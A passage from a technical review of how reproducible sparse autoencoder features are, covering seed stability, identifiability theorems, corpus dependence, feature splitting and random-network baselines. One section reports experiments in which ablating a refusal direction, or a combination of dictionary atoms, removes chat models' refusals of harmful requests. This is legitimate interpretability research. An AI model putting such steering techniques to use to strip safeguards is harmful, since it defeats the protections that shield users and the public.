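| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The stability of ReLU autoencoders comes with worse reconstruction. Stability also does not show that a dictionary has recovered the true features, since ReLU autoencoders recovered none of the known features in Tang and colleagues' tests.

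*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion and the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, TopK autoencoders were among the most consistent of seven types, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched atoms. Standard ReLU autoencoders did worse, partly because many of their atoms were rarely active and matched poorly. Nobody has fully explained the disagreement about ReLU, but the studies used different networks, measures and ways of choosing settings.

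The gap between the 0.80 and the 42% is also smaller than it looks, because the 0.80 is an average similarity and the 42% is a share of atoms. If 70% of atoms had perfect partners and the rest had partners with a similarity of 0.33, the average would be 0.80. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms as Paulo and Belrose, fitted them to the residual stream instead of an MLP, and selected the settings that gave the highest agreement. Their result shows that researchers can get a good deal of consistency if they aim for it.

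It also reports that atoms active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent ones. Agreement on a rare concept is therefore likely to be much lower than the overall average.

Song and colleagues support their case with a version of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem. A TopK encoder guarantees sparse codes, and training reduces the reconstruction error. They prove that if the encoder also recovers every sparse code from the activation that code produces, no two sparse codes can produce the same activation. With suitable data, two such fits must agree. But this version requires even more data than the original, about 4 × 10¹⁶ activations for 16,384 atoms with only two active at a time. The theorem shows that agreement is possible in principle, but Song and colleagues trained on 5 × 10⁸ activations, so it can't explain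 the 0.80.

### The same atoms with different codes

Even a perfectly repeatable dictionary may not give repeatable codes. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore include both in their definition. A type of autoencoder is nearly identifiable if any two independent fits, given unlimited data from the same distribution, have dictionaries D and D′ and encoders f and f′ such that

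‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every activation x. Here Π reorders the atoms and may flip their signs, and the two tolerances are ideally small.

They then prove an impossibility theorem. Some dictionaries allow any sparse encoder to have a rival that uses the same atoms and reconstructs every activation just as well, but activates different atoms on some inputs. The proof puts four atoms in one plane. With convenient numbers, they could be

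a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (2, 1)/√5, a₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) equals both 3a₁ + 3a₂ and √5a₃ + √5a₄. Two runs could learn dictionaries that contain all four atoms, but one could encode activations in the plane with a₁ and a₂ and the other with a₃ and a₄. A comparison of the dictionaries would show complete agreement, even though the codes had no active atom in common.

Two dictionaries can have similar atoms and still use different ones to represent the same input. Nelson and colleagues note that this is well known in sparse coding, but it is a useful warning for interpretability, where researchers had mostly compared directions. In the TopK autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues fit to Pythia-160M, matched atoms had an average similarity of 0.81, but the overlap of active atoms (intersection over union) was only 0.40. Each code had 40 active atoms, so two runs agreed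 on roughly 23 of them.

### A condition that makes both repeatable

The restricted isometry property would rule out such confusions, because it keeps different sparse codes from producing similar activations. But checking it is infeasible for a real dictionary. With 40 active atoms per code, the property must hold for every set of 80 atoms, and a dictionary of 4,096 atoms has about 10¹⁷⁰ such sets.

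Nelson and colleagues replace the property with an approximate version, in which the defining inequality has to hold only for sets of active atoms that come from two codes in the data. There are far fewer of these sets, but near-duplicate atoms still make δ, the constant in the inequality, large. Any two atoms in use appear together in at least one of the sets, so δ must be at least as large as the highest absolute similarity between any two atoms in use.

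Their main theorem is that two autoencoders have nearly the same atoms and codes if both meet this condition and reconstruct almost every activation well. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, if δ, the sparsity and the data distribution stay fixed. The theorem also requires that, for any given atom, two independent codes sometimes share that atom and no other. No two atoms may always occur together, which rules out the court opinions where legal language and Latin do. The coefficients for each set of active atoms must also vary enough to fill a region of space.

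The authors strengthened that last assumption after the paper was accepted, when they formalised the main argument in the proof language Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original version required the codes to vary within each active set of one autoencoder. The proof requires them to vary even among inputs that also share an active set in the other autoencoder.

The guarantee covers only the distribution used for fitting, and Nelson and colleagues say it may fail elsewhere. Two fits that agree on English web pages could disagree on Latin, because Latin might activate combinations of atoms that the condition never covered. The theorem also does not establish that the atoms are the true ones. It requires a limit on the largest departure from the isometry condition, but the researchers measure only the average departure on selected sets of atoms.

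### Near-perfect on synthetic data, no better on Pythia

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK design to bring real autoencoders closer to these conditions. They first allowed negative coefficients, so that one atom can represent a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty for departures from the isometry condition. Finally, they used an encoder that refines its code over five steps, because a single pass may be too simple to find the right code.

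They tested each version on artificial activations built from 4,096 random atoms and on activations from Pythia-160M. In the table, "atoms" is the average similarity of matched atoms and "codes" is the overlap of active atoms.

| Version | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: codes | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
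| With isometry penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the synthetic data, the full design was almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia, it reconstructed the activations best but was slightly less repeatable than plain TopK, and negative coefficients alone gave the best agreement between runs. The paper suggests that training probably gets stuck in different places in different runs, but also that the dictionary may be too small for real activations. The theorem doesn't settle the matter, because its guarantee becomes tight only as the error approaches zero, and even the full design left a squared error of 0.148 on activations of length one.

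A further check suggests that some of the agreement comes from the encoders. Nelson and colleagues replaced each trained encoder with a step-by-step search that used the same learned atoms. For the version with negative coefficients, this raised the overlap on synthetic data from 0.487 to 0.914 but lowered it on Pythia from 0.631 to 0.398. On Pythia, two encoders of the same simple form may choose the same code even where the atoms allow several.

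Brzozowski and Chung forced the dot product of each atom's encoder and decoder directions to equal one, which couples two sets of weights that ordinary training adjusts separately. With this constraint, dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B were more similar across random seeds and had almost no unused atoms.

### What the unstable atoms have in common

When an atom fails to reappear, the new dictionary may still cover the same region of activation space with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2. The unstable atoms of one run spanned a region with an effective dimension of about 59–65% of the whole space, compared with 80–81% for the stable atoms. The region of unstable atoms was reproducible, since its main directions in one run also described the unstable atoms of other runs well.

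They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty known features pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in a single plane. TopK autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but atoms for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. A plane has only two dimensions, so many pairs of atoms can describe whatever falls in it, and different runs find different pairs. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable atoms, but not that it produces all the unstable atoms in real models.

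In GPT-2, the unstable atoms were active less than half as often as stable ones and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The researchers also built a more stable dictionary, with almost no loss in reconstruction, by pooling atoms from several runs and keeping those that recurred most often. These results suggest that a dictionary's average performance depends little on its unstable atoms, but an atom with a small average effect on ordinary text may still be important on the few inputs where it is active.

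**Crowded atoms are more stable than isolated ones.** Lim and colleagues measured crowding as an atom's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In random pairs of a stable and an unstable atom on Pythia-70M, the stable atom was more crowded about 82% of the time but more frequently active only 61% of the time. They had expected isolated atoms to be more stable, reasoning that every run must find an isolated direction but has some freedom to rotate atoms in a dense region.

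Matched atoms were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had a correlation near zero. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of atoms in dense regions matching the wrong neighbour. Lim and colleagues suggest that dense regions contain important concepts that every run represents with several atoms. This is in some tension with the isometry condition, which favours atoms that overlap little. The finding also held only for TopK autoencoders at the layers and sizes they tested.

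### Reconstruction settles before the atoms do

More data helps, but a good reconstruction is no sign that there has been enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on reduced amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million activations. For Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions were already close to the reference at 5 million activations and generally very close at 25 million. The share of atoms that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion was much lower:

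| Activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active atoms over a batch instead of for each activation. At 5 million activations, matching atoms by encoder and by decoder already gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK atoms, so the dictionaries were somewhat related. But the partners pointed in quite different directions, with an average decoder similarity of 0.45.

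The study varied the amount of data and was not designed to test the effect of the random seed. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the fits had started from different values. Dictionaries trained from independent seeds might therefore agree less.

More data also doesn't seem to remove the disagreement completely. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

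### Whether matched atoms have the same effect

Matching is meant to carry a finding about an atom from one dictionary to another, and similar directions may not be enough for that. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed an atom's contribution from every activation in a layer, recorded the change in the model's output, and then did the same with its partner from another seed. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners.

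A formula from the same paper shows how demanding this is. At the layer itself, before the later layers have any influence, the relative squared difference between two atoms' contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their coefficients across inputs, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. The best possible r is cρ, which leaves a difference of 1 − c²ρ². To get this down to a quarter, the equivalent of Li's limit, cρ must be at least 0.87. Two atoms with a direction similarity of 0.7 therefore can't meet the limit at that layer, even if they are active on exactly the same inputs. Yet most studies would count them as the same feature. The formula is a good guide to the output too, since a rule based on it wrongly predicted at most 1.3% of the results on the main test images.

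Li's autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million activations, so the pass rates could be higher with more data. The rates also can't be assumed to hold for language models.

### Repeatable but wrong

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call repeatability a "bare minimum" for claims about a network's true mechanism. This is right for the claim that a dictionary lists the network's features, since two different lists can't both be the only correct one. But repeatability is too strict a test of a single atom, because an atom that doesn't reappear may be a real feature that the other run missed or represented with another atom. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, autoencoders with 160 atoms had to find 80 known features. The known features matched atoms in each dictionary with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between two dictionaries was only 0.77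 because they used their spare atoms differently.

Repeatability is also far from enough to show that a dictionary describes the model, because a new seed leaves the texts unchanged. If legal language and Latin always occur together in those texts, every run can find the same merged atom, and more runs would only make the researcher more confident in it. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, usually returns the same directions on each run, but this is no reason to think that the network uses them as separate variables. Few atoms recurred when Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained network, so repeatability depends partly on what the network has learned. But it doesn't show that the later layers use the recurring atoms.

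Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and intervene on the atoms. Removing an atom should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the matching behaviour, and neither change should affect other concepts. They advise treating a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition, since others may reconstruct the activations equally well.

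## What changes when the fitting data change

Repeated fits to one corpus can all contain an atom that would not appear in a fit to any other corpus. To find such atoms, researchers have to keep the network's weights fixed and change the texts. Changing the texts can also change the name researchers give to a fixed direction, and they noticed this problem first.

### One direction with several meanings

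In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the meaning of single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model. They used the standard method of reading the sentences on which a neuron has its highest values. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to people asking what a song means. Its top examples from Wikipedia described events and began with an exact date, while those from novels described characters taking something out of a bag or pocket. The network was the same each time, and each set of examples looked convincing on its own.

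Neuron 221 was not unusual. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists the researchers had drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists but in only 14% of the randomly drawn lists. Across four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. Lists for randomly chosen directions had patterns about as often as lists for neurons, at 82%, so finding a pattern in a direction's list is not evidence that the network uses that direction.

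Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each corpus occupies its own region of activation space. Suppose that along some direction, Quora questions about songs reach 6 and those about programming reach 3, while Wikipedia sentences about dated events reach 5 and those about census figures reach 2. The direction will look like a song detector on Quora and a date detector on Wikipedia, even if it represents neither.

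Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences of each corpus into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, it did for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the regularities found in one corpus did not extend to the other three. They therefore advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

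A new corpus changes the examples found for a neuron but not the neuron itself, whereas refitting a sparse autoencoder on new texts changes both the examples and the feature directions.

### A known direction that one corpus misses

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests, and a single direction in their activations can control this behaviour. Removing the direction prevents refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. The calculation uses no dictionary, and the interventions show that the model's later layers depend on the direction. A dictionary that lists the model's features ought to contain something close to this direction.

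In 2024, interpretability researchers tested whether this depends on the fitting data. They fitted two ReLU autoencoders, each with 32,768 atoms, to the middle of the residual stream of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. They used 400 million tokens of the Pile, which is largely web text, for one and 400 million tokens of conversations with chatbots for the other, with identical settings. They also put the model's chat formatting around the Pile passages so that formatting alone could not explain a difference.

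Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text:

| Fitting data | Test data | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Increase in the model's prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 |
| Chat | Web text | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 |

On these averages, the web dictionary looked only somewhat worse than the chat dictionary on chat data, but the gap was much wider for refusal. The researchers passed the activations for harmful and harmless requests through each autoencoder and recomputed the refusal direction from the rebuilt activations. The direction recomputed with the chat dictionary was considerably closer to the original. They then approximated the direction using small numbers of atoms from each dictionary. The web dictionary needed more than 32 atoms to improve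 on a single atom from the chat dictionary.

The atoms also differed in meaning. Two of the three most important atoms in the chat dictionary were active on the formatting markers at the end of harmful requests, and the third was active on the same markers after harmless ones. The web dictionary's top three included one that was often active at the end of the assistant's replies and one that was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web atom closest to the refusal direction seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, since it was active on words such as "bomb" wherever they occurred in a request.

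To compare the atoms' effects, the researchers removed one atom's direction d from every activation x while the model answered 100 harmful requests:

x′ = x − (x · d)d.

Removing the best chat atom suppressed more refusals than removing the best web atom, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

To separate the effect of the texts from that of the weights, the researchers also fitted dictionaries to the base model, the version of Qwen before its training as a chat assistant. A dictionary fitted to the base model on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one fitted to the chat model on web text. For this concept, the choice of texts mattered more than which version of the model was used.

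The experiment covered one small model, one kind of autoencoder and one fit per corpus, so it has no baseline for how much the dictionary would change with a new seed alone. Paulo and Belrose found that a new seed can replace more than half of a dictionary's atoms, so the single best atom may have been partly luck. The result of comparing 1 atom with 32 is less likely to be luck. Someone who had only the web dictionary could have wrongly concluded that the model has no compact representation of refusal. The researchers had hoped that one dictionary would work for any task, but they came to think this much less likely.

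### Why rare concepts get no atom

Requests for harmful help are rare in web text, and the fitting objective gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose that a concept occurs on a fraction p of the tokens, always with coefficient c, and that its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Without an atom for it, the squared error is c² each time it occurs. With an atom, the best coefficient is c − λ/2 because of shrinkage, and the error and the penalty together come to λc − λ²/4. The average gain from having the atom is therefore

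p(c² − λc + λ²/4) = p(c − λ/2)²,

provided that c is larger than λ/2. The gain is proportional to the concept's frequency, and a dictionary has a limited number of atoms, so a rare concept has to compete with everything else an atom could do.

With λ = 2, the atom for a concept with c = 5 lowers the objective by 16 per occurrence. If the concept occurs once in a million tokens, the average reduction is 0.000016 per token. Suppose two perpendicular concepts that already have atoms, with coefficients of 3 each, occur together on one token in a thousand. An additional merged atom would lower the objective on each such token from about 10 to 7.5, an average reduction of 0.0025. The merged atom adds no new information, yet it lowers the objective more than 150 times as much as the rare concept's only atom. In a corpus where the rare concept occurs once in a thousand tokens, its atom gives an average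 reduction of 0.016, more than the merged atom does. The network's weights, and how strongly it represents the concept, are the same in both cases.

The best evidence on concept frequency in a large model comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in 2024. Researchers fitted dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million atoms to it and looked for atoms that represent particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Elements that are common in text almost always had an atom, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own atom when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of atoms in use. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million atoms in use, so this frequency was a little below one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that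 occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion atoms in use.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found atoms for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no atom of its own, because several atoms can specify it together. Atoms for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" would be enough to pick out New York City, but someone monitoring individual atoms wouldn't see the concept.

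This evidence can't separate the effect of the dictionaries' fitting data from that of Claude's training data, because the two were closely similar. A rare element might lack a dictionary atom because the autoencoder seldom saw it or because Claude represents it weakly. For refusal, the Qwen experiment supports the first explanation, since the activations for both corpora came from the same network.

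There is also a theorem about frequency. Peng and colleagues rank a network's hypothetical true atoms by how often they are active in the fitting data. They prove that a near-optimal dictionary with m atoms recovers a true atom if its frequency is at least

C × (the total frequency of all true atoms ranked below the m-th),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. They also require the right sparsity and enough variety, so that no atom always accompanies another. The guarantee is weak for realistic dictionaries. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of atoms of the order of √m, or about 128 for a dictionary of 16,384. If they fall in proportion to the rank, as word frequencies roughly do, it covers hardly any. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem promises.

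*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs with labelled attributes. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for the atom that best matched this attribute showed it, apparently because the autoencoder had too few examples to learn from. The paper also reports that the matching scores of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 atoms. A larger dictionary has more atoms that could match a label by chance, so anyone counting the concepts it covers needs a stricter baseline.

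### Feature splitting and absorption

The atoms also depend on which concepts ever occur alone. A passage about a labrador is always about a dog, so a corpus contains no examples of labradors without dogs. Let the network's directions for "dog" and "labrador" have length one and a cosine similarity of cos θ, and suppose that a passage about a labrador contains each with coefficient 1. With separate atoms, the coefficients add up to 2. A single atom that points along the sum of the two directions needs a coefficient of only

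√(2 + 2 cos θ),

which is less than 2 unless the directions are identical. The sparsity penalty therefore falls if the "labrador" atom turns towards "dog" and the "dog" atom stays inactive on labradors. Nothing changes for other dogs, and the dictionary needs no extra atom.

This is called feature absorption. The general atom ends up with gaps, and a researcher who reads its top examples may not notice them. In a case Dorrell cites, an atom for words starting with S was inactive on the word "short", which had its own atom. The same pressure causes feature splitting when more atoms are available. Every breed gets an atom, and the general one disappears. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, San Francisco had one atom in the smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

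Dorrell's rule that no atom in an optimal dictionary is active only when another is comes from a more general condition on any two atoms d and e. Let z_d and z_e be their coefficients and cos θ the similarity of their directions. If there are tokens on which both are inactive, an optimal dictionary must satisfy

1 − cos θ ≤ (largest z_e on tokens where z_d = 0) / (average z_e on all tokens).

The left side measures how far apart the two directions are, and the right side measures how active e can be while d is inactive. If d is "dog" and e is "labrador", the right side is zero. The condition then holds only if the two directions are the same, which rules out a separate "labrador" atom.

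The full condition covers all the other atoms together. For each atom d, the values of 1 − cos θ for all the other atoms form a vector. This vector must be a weighted average of the codes on tokens where d is inactive, after each coefficient is divided by its atom's overall average. The condition holds at any local optimum of the penalised objective if the codes are optimal, which a real encoder's codes may not be. Dorrell also shows that if the number of atoms were unlimited, splitting would end at an optimum where no activation uses more than one atom and every direction from the dictionary's constant offset to the data has its own atom.

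Peng and colleagues predict something different, that large enough dictionaries contain both general and specific atoms. They tested this on their two embedding models and found an intermediate stage in which general atoms get lost. The table gives the share of inputs with a given prefix on which an atom was active:

| Dictionary size and atom | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 atoms: prefix "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
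| 2,048 atoms: prefix "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 atoms: prefix "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 atoms: prefix "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 atoms: prefix "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The general atom for "a" stopped covering most of the cases that had gained their own atoms. In still larger dictionaries, recovery of the general prefix improved again. Averaged over hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. The largest dictionary for one model had more than 114,000 pairs in which one atom seemed to be a special case of another, including pairs that formed a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane.

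The two results are compatible because the fitting objectives differ. Dorrell's objective penalizes every coefficient, so using one atom instead of two always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues used TopK autoencoders, which don't penalize a second atom as long as the limit k has not been reached. They allowed 32 active atoms in their small dictionaries and 128 in the largest ones. When they allowed 128 in the small dictionaries too, the temporary loss of the general atom "a" disappeared. A missing general concept may therefore simply reflect the sparsity setting.

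### Checking a dictionary on other corpora

The fitting data determine whether one atom is ever active without another, so Dorrell's condition can also show when a dictionary no longer suits new data. Dorrell tested it on a public dictionary of 24,576 atoms for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, fitted to OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. About 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5% of the tokens in the test sample, giving 14 million ordered pairs. None of these pairs violated the condition on OpenWebText, nor did any of the 77 million pairs obtained by lowering the cutoff to 0.2%.

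There were also no violations on English Wikipedia, the Pile or another large web corpus. On French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, Dorrell found pairs in which one atom was active only when another was. Looking up the same atoms on English web text shows how this happened:

- One atom responds in English text to foreign words such as "résumé" and the title of *Le Monde Diplomatique*. On French Wikipedia it is active almost everywhere, so atoms for ordinary grammar are active only together with it. On English text, those grammar atoms are active almost always without it, in one case on 2,115 of 2,129 occasions.
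- Another atom responds to stray spaces in English prose, and a second to islands and beaches. The two are never active together there. In Python code, the "stray space" atom is active on indentation, and the "islands and beaches" atom is active only within deeper levels of indentation.

The islands atom is an example of the BERT illusion in an SAE. A researcher would call it a geographical atom if its top examples came from web pages, but a formatting atom if they came from Python files.

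**A violation means that the dictionary is not optimal for the new data.** An ideal fit to French text would have different atoms or codes. The violation does not show that the network treats one concept as a special case of another, or that the network does not use the direction. The "foreign word" direction might represent French in general, in which case the atom is a reasonable model feature with too narrow a label. Or all French activations might happen to share the direction even though it plays no role in the later layers. Telling these possibilities apart requires an intervention on French text.

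A lack of violations is even less informative. The right side of the inequality is a maximum, so one exceptional token can be enough to satisfy it. Suppose the "labrador" atom has coefficient 2 on 1% of tokens, for an average of 0.02, and is also active once on a mention of Labrador, the region of Canada, where no dog is present. The right side is then 2/0.02 = 100, while the left side can never exceed 2. The test also left out rarely active atoms, which are the most likely to depend on the corpus.

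Dorrell's other experiment shows how much the pairwise test can miss. It used the same English text but applied the layer-8 dictionary to the activations of other layers:

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (fitted here) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

At layer 7, the reconstruction error had doubled, but no pairs failed the test. At layer 10, the reconstruction was worse than guessing the average activation every time, yet only three pairs failed. Reconstruction error is therefore the more sensitive measure here, though the test takes little compute and a failure is worth investigating.

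### Fitting to text that the model writes

If every corpus affects the dictionary, one remedy is to have each model write its own fitting data, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) did in *FaithfulSAE*. They prompted each model with only the beginning-of-text marker and sampled about 100 million tokens in most cases. In D̂ = F(θ, P, m, s), the texts P then depend on the weights θ. Cho and colleagues suspected that fitting on outside texts a model has not learned to handle leads to unstable atoms and "fake features" that misrepresent its activations.

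They fitted TopK autoencoders with two seeds on each corpus and counted the shared atoms at the usual threshold of 0.7. The first comparison was with collections of instructions and answers, which differ from what the base models of the Pythia family had seen in training:

| Fitting data | Shared atoms, Pythia 1.4B | Shared atoms, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
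| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The advantage of using the model's own text is clear for the larger model. For the smaller one, it is clear only over FLAN, because the difference from Alpaca is about 10 atoms out of 14,336. For both models, their own text also gave more repeatable atoms than text written by the other Pythia model.

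Ordinary web text is a harder standard, and most researchers use it. Five other models gave these results:

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | The model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54.1% | 52.1% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.8% | 57.9% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 9.4% | 9.1% |

Text the models wrote themselves scored below both web corpora in four of the five models, and below only the better one in the fifth. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models know, while the samples the models wrote were too narrow. In Gemma's sample, for example, only 0.4% of the words and word pieces in its vocabulary appeared as the first token.

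Self-written text did better on other measures. Simple classifiers trained on the output of dictionaries fitted to it did best in 12 of 18 comparisons. Cho and colleagues also treated atoms as fake if they were active on more than 10% of randomly generated tokens, and the share of such atoms was lower with self-written text in five of seven models. Whether this measures fakeness is debatable, because a network could have a real variable for nonsensical text, and an atom for that variable would be active on random tokens and count as fake.

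Fitting a dictionary to text the model wrote itself usefully removes the researcher's choice of corpus, but the dictionary still describes the model on one particular distribution. A model that imitates its training text will seldom write about whatever was rare in that text, so the frequency argument applies to its own samples too. Users may also ask a deployed model for things it would hardly ever write unprompted.

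### Dictionaries that carry over

Other experiments suggest that dictionaries are less tied to their data than the refusal study implies. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fitted TopK dictionaries of 65,536 atoms to six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text. They then applied the dictionaries to conversations and to the chat versions of the same models. Moving from general text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 or 3. As in the study of Qwen 1.5, changing the texts had a larger effect than changing the weights. Unexplained variance rose very little in either step for the two Qwen 2.5 models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the models' original training data.

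Dictionaries fitted directly to the chat models on conversations were still better, even with only a quarter as many tokens. Like fitting, the average error also gives little weight to rare concepts, so a dictionary can transfer well on average and still miss a concept that a safety researcher needs.

Galichin and colleagues also examined refusal, in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the atoms of the base-model dictionary whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. With 64 atoms, the approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounted for only about a quarter of that direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Yet removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding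 it to the activations for harmless requests produced refusals about half the time.

So a dictionary fitted to the base model alone contained enough to control refusal, but only through a combination of dozens of atoms. This fits the Qwen 1.5 result, in which the web dictionary needed more than 32 atoms to improve on one chat atom. In the dictionaries fitted to general text, the concept was at least partly present, but scattered across atoms that a researcher would have had little reason to connect without already knowing the refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. The experiment supports this for refusal, though a dictionary fitted to the base model is poorly suited to finding features that the base model lacks.

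Peng and colleagues made the broadest comparison of corpora. They fitted dictionaries of 16,384 atoms to five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia data and one with no Wikipedia data. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms in one dictionary had a match in another with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually near zero. Atoms that were common in both corpora were more likely to match, as expected from the frequency argument.

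This is good evidence against the view that atoms are artefacts of one corpus. But the upper figures may be too high, because one of the five collections was the full set from which the others came. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, since directions with similar variance can swap or rotate after a small change in the data. Without a second fit to the same texts, we can't tell how many of the unmatched atoms were specific to a corpus. The atoms that match are better candidates for model features, but matching doesn't prove that they are.

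### Using dictionaries to study the data

A dictionary's dependence on its corpus is an advantage for researchers who want to learn about the corpus. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends fitting an autoencoder to the activations or embeddings of a dataset's texts and reading the labelled atoms as a list of the concepts in the dataset.

When a dictionary is used to study a dataset, it doesn't matter whether later layers use an atom. The network only has to place similar texts near each other, and the researcher can check a proposed concept by reading the texts. The changing meanings of BERT's neuron 221 would count as findings about Quora, Wikipedia and novels. But if only a handful of documents in a large collection discuss a topic, the dictionary will probably still have no atom for it, so a missing atom is no more reliable as evidence about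 the dataset than about the network.

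## Whether a feature reflects what the network computes

An atom that recurs on every corpus can still reflect the texts rather than anything the network learned. To check for this, researchers fit a second dictionary on the same texts after replacing the network's weights with random ones. If it looks as good as the dictionary from the trained network, then looking good is not evidence that a dictionary reflects learned computation.

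### Random networks with interpretable atoms

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted TopK autoencoders to the residual stream of several versions of each network:

- the trained network
- the network as it was before training
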